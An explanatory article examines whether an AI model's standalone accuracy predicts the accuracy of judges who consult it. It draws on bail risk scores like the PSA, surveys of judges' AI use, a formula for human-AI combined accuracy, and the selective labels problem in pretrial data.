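# Does a model's accuracy on its own predict the decisions of judges who consult it?

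## How courts use model advice and what each kind of test measures

Judges in many criminal courts see the output of a statistical model when they make decisions. American courts have used algorithms to assess defendants' pretrial risk since at least the 1970s, and Kentucky has done so since 1976, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). Language models, which generate text, reached the courts only in the past few years, and judges and their clerks use them for research, summaries and sometimes drafts. Researchers mostly test such models with no judge involved. Does a good result on such a test mean that judges will decide better with the model's advice? If not, what would a court have to measure instead?

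### Bail and sentencing

Soon after an arrest in the United States, the defendant has a short hearing, called the first appearance, at which a judge decides the terms on which the defendant will wait for trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studies these hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge has two options. A signature bond, called release on one's own recognizance elsewhere, lets the defendant go without depositing any money. Cash bail requires a deposit before release, in an amount the judge sets. The choice does not fully determine who stays in jail. Some defendants pay the bail and go home, and some who receive a signature bond stay in jail because immigration officials or another criminal justice agency have asked the jail to hold them.

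Bail has two legal purposes, according to McKay: to protect the community from further crime and to give the defendant a reason to come back to court. Both depend on a forecast of what the defendant will do in the next few months. A wrong forecast does harm whether it leads to release or to detention. In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested a man on drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not raise the $7,500 bail that the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make a defendant lose a job, and they make a conviction more likely because people in jail plead guilty more often.

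Sentencing comes later, after a guilty plea or a verdict, and the forecast matters less there. The defendant has lost the presumption of innocence, so punishment becomes a legitimate aim alongside deterrence, rehabilitation and public safety. The law usually gives the judge a range of sentences to choose from. A judge who sends a low-risk defendant to prison for a serious crime may have predicted the risk correctly but think the crime deserves prison. At a bail hearing the forecast is most of the legal question, so it is much easier to say what the correct decision would have been.

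### How a pretrial tool turns facts into a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used US pretrial tool, shows how simple a risk score can be. It uses nine facts about the defendant to predict three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Age is the only demographic fact. The tool does not use race or gender, as Ben-Michael and colleagues point out. The points in the table below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by the organisation that provides the tool. Two of the nine facts have a variant, so the table has eleven rows of facts.

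| Fact about the defendant | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
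| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Missed court date in the past two years | 2 (4 if two or more) | 1 (2 if two or more) | – |
| Missed court date longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The tool then converts the point totals for missed court dates and for new arrests into separate scores from 1 to 6, where 1 is the lowest risk. The scores cover unequal ranges of points; for example, any total from 9 to 13 on the new-arrest scale gives a 6. Points for violent arrest become a yes-or-no flag, which is "yes" at 4 points or more.

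For example, a 21-year-old charged with drug possession might have another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. For missing court, the pending charge and the conviction add 1 point each and the missed date adds 2, for a total of 4 and a score of 4. For a new arrest, age adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, and the conviction and missed date 1 each, for a total of 7 and a score of 5. For a violent arrest, the total is 2, too low for a flag. If the same person were 23, the new-arrest total would fall to 5 and the score to 4. If the current charge were violent, the person would be flagged, but the other two scores would stay the same because they don't depend on the current charge.

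The tool also predicts arrests rather than crimes. A citation or summons counts as a new arrest, and a person who offends without the police noticing counts as a success.

Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), software must calculate the scores, and staff may not do it by hand. The report to the judge must show the three scores separately, never combined into one number, along with the defendant's result on each of the nine facts. The judge can therefore check why a score is high.

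### From a score to a recommendation

A risk score, such as a 5 for new arrests, is only a forecast, while a recommendation is a suggested decision, such as release or cash bail, that a fixed rule derives from the score. For the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the rule is local. Before using the tool, a court system must draw up what Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls a Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. The *PSA Scoring App*, software for courts, has the local matrix built in and produces the report. In Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment*, an illustration that Fresno County, California, publishes, scores of 1 and 2 lead to release on recognizance and scores of 5 and 6 lead to release with pretrial services. Dane County's formula, called the decision-making framework, combines the three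 PSA scores with other information, including the county's resources, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond.

The same defendant, with the same scores, could thus get different recommendations in neighboring counties without either county misjudging the risk. A recommendation combines a forecast with someone's judgment about how much risk is acceptable. McKay, reporting the work of the economist Alex Albright, describes a range of arrangements. At one end, the judge gets no algorithmic information. Next come courts that give the judge a prediction, then courts that add a recommendation, and at the far end a rule decides without a judge. Public debate tends to focus on the two ends, but pretrial courts mostly work in the middle, where a court can add or drop a recommendation without changing its predictions. A test of the predictions would not detect this change.

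### What a language model gives a judge

Language models give judges written text, such as summaries of testimony. In *Judging AI* (2025), a federal judge describes trying this after presiding over a challenge to a Texas election law, a trial with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. With help from Merlin, a company that makes document-search software for litigation, the judge requested a summary of the testimony on curbside voting and received it in seconds, with links to the lines of transcript behind each statement. An intern had summarised one witness's testimony on curbside voting. The judge found the intern's summary more focused and the machine's slightly more general, and used the machine's as a starting point for reviewing the evidence.

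The model had more trouble when the judge asked it to draft findings of fact and conclusions of law on one claim, about a limit on paid canvassing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model by 2026, first produced 1,685 summaries of the documents and then a 12-page answer, of which two or three pages were relevant. Much of the rest dealt with other parts of the statute, or with parties who had not challenged the canvassing rule, some of whom had left the case. The model applied the same legal standard as the judge, but the judge suspected that it did so only because the plaintiffs, who favoured that standard, had filed more briefs. The experiment did not affect the ruling because the judge ran it after publishing the real findings, partly out of concern that a judge who sees a draft first may anchor on it.

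*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how many federal judges work with such text. In December 2025, the researchers sent a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges, stratified by type of judge, and received 112 responses (22.3%). Bankruptcy judges answered most often (33.7%) and appeals judges least (11.8%, or six people). With 112 responses, a finding of 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. That margin does not account for differences between judges who answered and those who didn't. Enthusiasts may have replied more readily, and judges who prefer to keep quiet about their use may not have replied at all.

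Of the 112, 38.4% had never used any of the twelve AI tools on the list in their work, and 22.4% used at least one every week or every day. The rest used them monthly or rarely. Legal research was much the most common task, which 30.0% reported, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Very few judges reported anything closer to the ruling itself:

- 4.5% used AI to inform decisions (five judges of the 110 who answered this question)
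- 1.8% used it to make decisions (two judges)
- 1.8% used it to draft documents that they file in cases (two judges)

These numbers are low, and they probably understate use slightly. Fifteen judges who said they did not use AI in their work had earlier reported using one of the tools. Judges also reported on their clerks' use: 39.8% said that others in chambers used AI for legal research, while several did not know what their staff did. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to have under-reported their clerks' use than over-reported it. The known failures came from staff. PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026), relaying Reuters, notes that two judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. Research is also a form of advice. One judge in the survey described a clerk who, out of curiosity,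 had an AI tool write a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist.

The situation in Brazil is very different. Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* reports a survey of 1,041 judges by the National Council of Justice, which administers the country's courts. It found that 84% of judges use AI at work, up from 13.3% in 2024, though the increase is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing. Among users, 67.3% use it to draft case documents and 66.1% to summarise case files. Nearly all of the judges (97.1%) say they always review what the tools produce, and 62.1% of users say they never disclose the use in their documents. Brazil has about 83 million pending cases and 19,000 judges, which may partly explain why so many judges use AI.

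The American survey also covered different judges from those who see the PSA. State and county courts make most bail decisions, and Jaitley and colleagues did not survey them. So the courts that have used risk scores longest are mostly not the ones whose use of language models is best documented.

### What a benchmark, a validation study and a field trial measure

A full evaluation compares three ways of deciding the same cases. In *judge alone*, the judge decides without the model. In *model alone*, the court carries out the model's recommendation. In *judge with model*, the judge sees the model's advice and then decides.

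Ben-Michael and colleagues formalize this for bail. For each defendant, let *A* be the model's recommendation, *D*(0) the judge's decision without seeing it, and *D*(1) the judge's decision after seeing it. Each equals 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond. Let *Y*(0) be 1 if the defendant would have the bad outcome under study, such as a missed court date, on a signature bond, and 0 otherwise. (The zero in *Y*(0) refers to the signature bond, not to the absence of advice.) A decision is correct when it equals *Y*(0). Testing the model alone compares *A* with *Y*(0), testing the judge alone compares *D*(0) with *Y*(0), and testing the judge with the model compares *D*(1) with *Y*(0). Standalone accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's own output is right, depends only on *A* and *Y*(0), not on either of the judge's decisions.

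A benchmark measures a model's accuracy on its own, using a fixed set of questions whose answers the testers already know. Language models used in court have benchmark results, for instance on legal questions with known answers. Much of what a judge might want from a language model, such as a draft of findings after a long trial, has no known correct answer to score it against.

Risk scores usually go through a validation study, in which researchers compute scores from the records of past defendants and compare them with what those defendants went on to do. *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment* (Brittain, Georges and Martin, 2021) did this with the PSA scores of 15,931 people in Volusia County, Florida, from 2016 and 2017. This is also a test of the model alone, and it covers only part of what the model contributes, because it tests the score but not the local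 rule that turns the score into a recommendation. It also depends on outcomes that can be observed only if a defendant is released from jail.

A field trial can measure how a model's advice affects a judge's decisions. In Dane County, the judge received the PSA at randomly chosen hearings, so the cases without it show how the judge decided alone and the cases with it show how the judge decided with the model. The formula alone did not set bail for any group of defendants, but researchers could compute what it would have recommended in every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this to put limits on how well the model alone could have done. They found that giving the judge the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

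Even a field trial measures the accuracy of judges' decisions only if its designers set it up to do so. Many designers would only compare how often judges imposed cash bail and how often defendants missed court, with and without the advice. Suppose that with the advice, cash bail becomes rarer and missed court dates slightly more common. Judges may have released many people who would return to court and a few who would not, or they may have become more lenient with everyone and no better at telling the two groups apart. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to compare each decision with what that defendant would have done on release.

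## How following and overriding turn model accuracy into decision accuracy

Once researchers know which decisions were correct, they can work out how a model's accuracy affects the accuracy of the judges who use it. When a judge chooses between two options, such as cash bail and a signature bond, each case belongs to one of four groups before the judge sees any advice: the judge and the model are both right, only the model is right, only the judge is right, or both are wrong. Because there are only two options, the judge and the model disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

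### Counting the correct decisions

Now the judge sees the recommendation. Assume that judges keep their answer whenever the model agrees with it. Cases that both had right stay right, and cases that both had wrong stay wrong, so the advice matters only where the two disagree. If only the model is right, the judge reaches the correct decision by switching. If only the judge is right, the judge has to resist the advice. Adding up the correct decisions gives:

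accuracy of judge with model = *b* + (*m* × *s*) + (*j* × *r*)

Here *b* is the share of cases in which both the model and the judge are right, *m* the share in which only the model is right, and *j* the share in which only the judge is right. *s* is how often judges switch to the model's answer when only the model is right, and *r* is how often they keep their own answer when only they are right. The judge's accuracy alone is *b* + *j*. The model's standalone accuracy is *b* + *m*, which does not measure *j*, *s* or *r*. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of work on AI explanations, calls *s* "relative AI reliance" and *r* "relative self-reliance".

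The assumption that judges keep an answer the model agrees with is a simplification, but medical data suggest that it causes little error. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected the records of seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in five of the studies), and then gave a final diagnosis. The formula's result, calculated from their counts, differs from the clinicians' actual final accuracy by about two percentage points in a small X-ray study and by less than one point in each of the other six. The formula needs more terms when there are more than two options, as when a judge sets an amount of bail, because the judge and the model can then disagree and both be wrong. The judge can also settle on an answer that neither began with, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity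 in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out.

### How a less accurate model can lead to better decisions

Suppose judges alone decide 70 of every 100 cases correctly, and a court can choose between two models. The figures are invented.

| Per 100 cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 55 |
| Only the model right | 20 | 20 |
| Only the judge right | 10 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 |
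| **Model alone** | **80** | **75** |
| Judges switch to good advice | 40% | 70% |
| Judges switch to bad advice | 50% | 20% |
| **Judge with model** | **73** | **81** |
| Possible range for judge with model | 60 to 90 | 55 to 90 |

With model A, judges accept 8 of the 20 pieces of good advice and keep 5 of the 10 answers that only they had right, for 60 + 8 + 5 = 73 correct decisions. With model B, they accept 14 of 20 and keep 12 of 15, for 55 + 14 + 12 = 81. A court that chose by standalone accuracy would pick model A and get eight more decisions wrong in every 100.

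The ranges in the last row show the lowest and highest scores the judges could get with the model's advice. At the lowest, they reject the advice whenever it would correct them and accept it whenever it would mislead them, so they are right only in the cases that both they and the model had right. At the highest, they are right whenever either was. The range would be wider if the court knew only that its judges score 70 and the model 80. Judge and model might then both be right in as few as 50 cases or as many as 70, so the judge with the model could score anywhere from 50 to 100.

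Complementarity is the case in which the judge with the model does better than either one alone. Model B achieves it, since 81 is above both 70 and 75. Model A does not, because the judge with the model is three points more accurate than the judge alone but seven points less accurate than the model alone. Campagner and colleagues prove that, if people keep the answers the model agrees with, complementarity occurs exactly when two conditions hold. Judges must gain more correct decisions by accepting good advice than they lose by accepting bad advice, and save more by overriding bad advice than they lose by overriding good advice. Model A meets the first condition (8 against 5) but not the second (5 against 12).

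The reversal in this example comes from the judges responding differently to the two models. If they responded to model A as they do to model B, they would get 82 right with A, one more than with B. The example therefore matters only if people do respond differently to different models, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they saw. The recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately. They spent less time on each résumé and more often just took the candidate that the AI recommended.

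### Overlapping errors

The formula can be rearranged to show what the overlap between judge and model does. If *a* is the model's standalone accuracy and *h* is the accuracy of the judge alone, then:

accuracy of judge with model = (*s* × *a*) + (*r* × *h*) − (*s* + *r* − 1) × *b*

The term *s* + *r* − 1 is the rate of switching to good advice minus the rate of switching to bad advice, so it measures how well judges tell the two apart. For model B it is 70% − 20%, or 0.5. For model A it is −0.1, because those judges accept bad advice slightly more often than good. When the term is zero, the accuracy of the judge with the model is a weighted average of their separate accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one. When it is positive, and the separate accuracies and switching rates stay the same, the judge gains less from the model the more correct answers they share. Suppose model B still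 had 75 correct answers but shared 65 of them with the judge instead of 55. With the same switching rates, the judge's score with the model would fall from 81 to 76, although neither would be less accurate alone.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe another way that overlap does harm. They model evidence as a set of separate cues, some of which the person and the AI share. Someone who doesn't notice the sharing counts those cues twice. At a bail hearing, for example, the judge can read about missed court dates in the file, and the PSA also counts them. A judge who has already held them against the defendant and then treats the score as fresh evidence has counted them twice. In their model, a more capable AI can make such a person less accurate. If the person gives the AI's evidence full weight, this can happen once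 they already hold more than half of its cues. At half weight, the threshold rises to three quarters, so some distrust protects them.

Kong and colleagues' evidence for this is thinner than their theory. They used ChatBench, in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both old models by 2026. Help from the AI raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone would have done better than the people using it. People and AI shared few cues in this data, so it provides little evidence on whether people count shared evidence twice.

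Forecasting is closer to what a bail judge does. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes how human and model errors must relate for collaboration to improve results, and finds that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people helped little.

### Errors that judges can detect

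A judge can override a wrong recommendation only if something about it looks wrong. If the score leaves out a pending charge, the judge can easily catch the error because the report lists the charge. But when a score is calculated correctly from its nine facts and is still wrong about the defendant, the judge sees no sign of the error. Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many of their errors are easy for judges to catch.

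Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider fixed rules that turn two probability forecasts into one decision, where both forecasts are calibrated (events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time). They show that unless a rule almost always follows the same forecaster, it will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two. The only arrangement that can be guaranteed to avoid this is one where one party steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors.

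Giving up some model accuracy may be worthwhile if it makes errors easier for people to spot. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argued that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) combines one model that builds people's trust with another that corrects their errors. Each is less accurate alone than a standard model, but the paper reports team accuracy up to 9% higher.

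Explanations are the usual proposal for making errors visible, but *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that they rarely lead to complementarity unless they let the user check the answer. The best court example of checkable advice concerns default judgments, in which a plaintiff wins because the defendant never responds. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have about four minutes to check each debt collection case against more than a dozen legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant on GPT-4.1, another old model, that marks whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the supporting passages from the file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it.

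Averaged across the requirements, students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often than students without it, and they took about a quarter less time. On the date of the last payment, which decides whether the creditor sued too late, students alone were right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87% and students with the assistant 88%. On whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, students alone were right 90% of the time, the assistant alone 93% and students with the assistant 91%. Students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the advantage was small and not statistically significant. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that students without it got right. The students had up to ten minutes per case, so court staff with four minutes might check less.

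### Skill in telling good advice from bad

Even when there are signs that a model is wrong, people differ in how well they use them, and their final accuracy doesn't show who uses them well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that the same gain can come from accepting correct advice more often or from getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. If a court replaces its model with a worse one, judges who merely accept more advice will do worse, while judges who can tell the difference have some protection.

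The two rates vary widely across the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Switched to good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
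| Lesions, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions, video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

The colorectal AI was 73% accurate, and only the heart-trace AI in the set was less accurate. It added about three points to the clinicians' accuracy, while the knee-scan AI, at 80%, added one. The tasks and clinicians differ, so this is not a clean comparison of models, but it is a real case of the pattern in the invented example.

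In the first four studies the AI was better than the clinicians, and clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone, apparently because they overrode it too much. They resisted bad advice at least 85% of the time but accepted good advice at most 41% of the time. Campagner and colleagues call the drop below the AI's accuracy a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, but their counts don't fit that explanation well. The procedure may have encouraged overriding, because clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have recorded. A judge who reads a risk score before deciding has not committed to anything, so the balance between following and overriding could be quite different in court. Some judges override well, though the field evidence suggests that they are a minority.

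People can achieve complementarity without using the advice well. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone, but they scored far below a rational user of the same information. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, with no detectable improvement overall.

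### When standalone accuracy is enough

If judges nearly always follow the model's recommendation, *s* is close to 1 and *r* is close to 0, so the formula reduces to approximately *b* + *m*, the model's standalone accuracy. If the judges with model A had accepted 95% of its advice, whether right or wrong, they would have been right 79.5% of the time, compared with 80% for the model alone. A standalone test predicts decision accuracy well in such a court only because the judges contribute almost nothing to the decisions.

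Standalone accuracy also ranks models correctly when their errors are unrelated to the judge's and judges respond to each model in the same way. Both conditions are necessary. For example, judges might be right 70% of the time alone. When the model disagrees with them, they might switch to its answer 70% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. Each extra point of model accuracy would then add only about a third of a point to the accuracy of their decisions. Unrelated errors are unlikely in bail cases, because the judge and the risk score use much of the same criminal record.

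### What experiments find on average

The broadest evidence on how people do with AI advice comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The 370 resulting effect sizes are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Humans with AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of humans or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

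The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose among a fixed set of options, as a bail judge does (*g* = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing text, showed a gain of 0.19 that was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant. These results only weakly support expecting more from a language model that drafts than from a score that advises, because there were only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks and the analysis did not examine whether rulings were legally sound.

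Whether the humans or the AI did better alone mattered more. When the humans did better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on its own at each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

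Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The formula points to a simpler reason that may also apply. When the AI is 18 points more accurate, as it was with the hotel reviews, there must be at least 18 cases in 100 that only the AI gets right. Each time people fail to switch to the AI's answer in one of those cases, they make an error that the AI did not.

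A court may reasonably care more about whether people decide better with a model than without one. The law generally leaves the decision to the judge, so using the model alone is not an option, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept the comparison with humans alone where full automation is ruled out. On average, people in the experiments did better with a model than without one. But the experiments varied enormously, and the participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers, so the average is a poor guide to any particular courtroom.

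Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, humans with AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of humans alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 171 of the effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though this is a correlation across experiments.

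Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic reading of the 2024 result. Only ten of its 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers had been right. A typical participant did about 30 trials in one session with no practice or feedback, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. With feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did worse (−0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies could account for the gap. If feedback does help, bail judges are poorly placed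 to benefit, because no one can tell them whether a defendant they detained would have come back to court.

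## Why detention hides the outcomes needed to score judges and models

The invented example of models A and B assumed that someone knew the correct decision in every case, which is not true in bail courts. The court learns whether a released defendant came back, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if free. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions they want to score also determine which outcomes they can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes past bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools exist to predict. Dane County has a milder version of the problem, since researchers can see what defendants did after paying cash bail but not what they would have done on a signature bond.

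### How the same records can fit opposite conclusions

Suppose a judge decides 100 cases without advice, releasing 60 defendants and detaining 40. Researchers later compute what a model would have recommended in each case. The table uses invented figures to show two possibilities for what the detained defendants would have done if released.

| Judge's decision | Model's recommendation | Defendants | Missed court, from records | Would miss court if released: possibility 1 | Would miss court if released: possibility 2 |
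|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Release | Detain | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Detain | Release | 15 | unknown | 12 | 2 |
| Detain | Detain | 25 | unknown | 15 | 23 |
| **Model correct** | | | 48 of 60 (80%) | 66 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| **Judge correct** | | | 52 of 60 (87%) | 79 of 100 | 77 of 100 |

The model is right for 80% of the released defendants. Under possibility 1, the judge had good reasons for detaining most of the 15 people the model would have released, perhaps because of something that came out in court but is not in the file. The model's overall accuracy is then 66%, 13 points below the judge's. Under possibility 2, 13 of those 15 would have come back to court, and the model's overall accuracy is 84%, 7 points above the judge's. The court's records are identical either way. Without further assumptions, they show only that the model is right in 48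 to 88 of the 100 cases and the judge in 52 to 92. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not narrow these ranges.

The judge's 87% is also misleading because it cannot include false positives. It counts false negatives, the released people who missed court, but false positives are the people the judge detained needlessly, and they are all missing from the sample.

In practice, the defendants judges detain differ greatly from those they release. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) covers about 569,000 bail decisions from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 72% of the defendants. Of those they detained, 79.3% had missed court before, compared with 40.9% of those they released, and 50.5% had a felony conviction, compared with 20.0%.

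A test on released people can overstate or understate a model's accuracy on all defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig trained a model to predict who would miss court and tested it on defendants whom other judges had released. It gave the higher risk to the person who missed court in about 69% of pairs where only one did. The model might do better on all defendants, because judges had already detained many of the people with the longest records, and those who remain are more alike and so harder to rank. But if judges also detained people for reasons not recorded in the file, the model will underestimate the risk of the detained and do worse.

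Selective labels also affect how developers build a model. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained on released defendants learns how likely people with a given record are to miss court when a judge has chosen to release them, rather than how likely all people with that record are to miss court. If judges almost never release people charged with some offence, the model has almost no outcomes to learn from for that offence.

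Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes, for instance by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) applies five of these methods to models that predict whether defendants will miss court, and notes that all such methods depend on unverifiable assumptions. Randomising the advice, as in Dane County, does not reveal the missing outcomes either.

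### Comparing lenient and strict judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known claim that a model alone would beat judges. It uses the same New York City records from 2008 to 2013. Its machine-learning model was trained on the defendants whom judges released, and used the current charge, criminal record and age to predict who would miss court. New York law at the time required judges to set bail by the risk of missing court, so the model predicted the outcome that judges were supposed to consider.

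Researchers got around the missing outcomes by using differences between judges. Which judge a defendant gets depends mostly on who is on duty. Rambachan and Ludwig checked that, within the same courtroom, shift, weekday and month, judges who release more people do not get easier cases. This is called quasi-random assignment because cases are assigned almost as if by lottery. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar people and make different choices about them.

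The comparison uses a technique that *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls contraction. Suppose that lenient and strict judges each see 1,000 similar defendants (again, the figures are invented):

1. The lenient judges release 850 people, of whom 130 miss court.
2. The strict judges release 750, of whom 100 miss court. Detaining 100 more people has prevented 30 missed appearances.
3. Researchers take the 850 people whom the lenient judges released, rank them by the model's predicted risk, and remove the 100 at the top. The records show that 45 of these 100 missed court.
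4. That leaves 750 released people, of whom 85 missed court. The model has done better than the strict judges with the same number of people in jail.

This approach requires no guesses about outcomes, because the model only adds detentions to those the lenient judges already ordered. In the New York data, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model would have chosen the additional detentions better than the stricter judges did. The stricter judges drew their additional detentions from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of detaining the next-riskiest defendants.

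Contraction scores a lenient judge and the model together, rather than the model alone, because the model never releases anyone whom the lenient judges detained. The judge first decides whom to detain, and the model then chooses more people to detain from those the judge released, so whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom contributes to the result. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and describes its result as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges, which is a weaker claim than people usually take from this work.

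### The simulated gains and what they assume

The best-known numbers come from a simulation in which the court detains defendants in order of the model's predicted risk, starting with the highest. Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US Justice Department summary of a 2017 draft, reports that if the court detained as many people as the judges did, missed court would fall by 24.7% and other kinds of crime by 11.1%. If it kept missed court at the same level, it could detain 42.0% fewer people. Kleinberg and colleagues often use "crime" as shorthand for missing court, so a reader who sees only the 24.7% can easily mistake it for a fall in offending.

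In the sample that Rambachan and Ludwig drew from these records, judges detained about 28 of every 100 defendants, and about 11 of every 100 were released and missed court. Gains as large as those in the simulation would cut the number who missed court to about 8, or the number detained to about 16.

Unlike contraction, the simulation releases some people whom every judge in the comparison might have detained. It therefore relies on the assumption that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Lenient judges help test this assumption because they released many people whom strict judges would have jailed. But even the most lenient judges detained some defendants, and the riskier those defendants were than their records suggested, the smaller the real gain would be.

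The simulation also treats bail as a choice between release and detention, although judges set an amount and some defendants pay it. Ouss and Stevenson (2022), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, studied a prosecutor's reform that sharply reduced the use of low cash bail without changing how many people were in jail. They found no evidence that having money at stake kept people from missing court or committing crimes. If it has no such effect, the simplification may matter less, because people who pay a small bail can stand in for people released without paying.

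For a court, the simulation's most important assumption is that the court follows the model's ranking. Detention falls by 42% in the simulation because the court releases the people the model rates as safe, including those a judge wanted to detain. A judge who receives the same ranking as advice can ignore it. If judges follow only some of the advice, detention may not fall proportionally. They might accept the model's advice to detain and reject its advice to release, which would increase the jail population.

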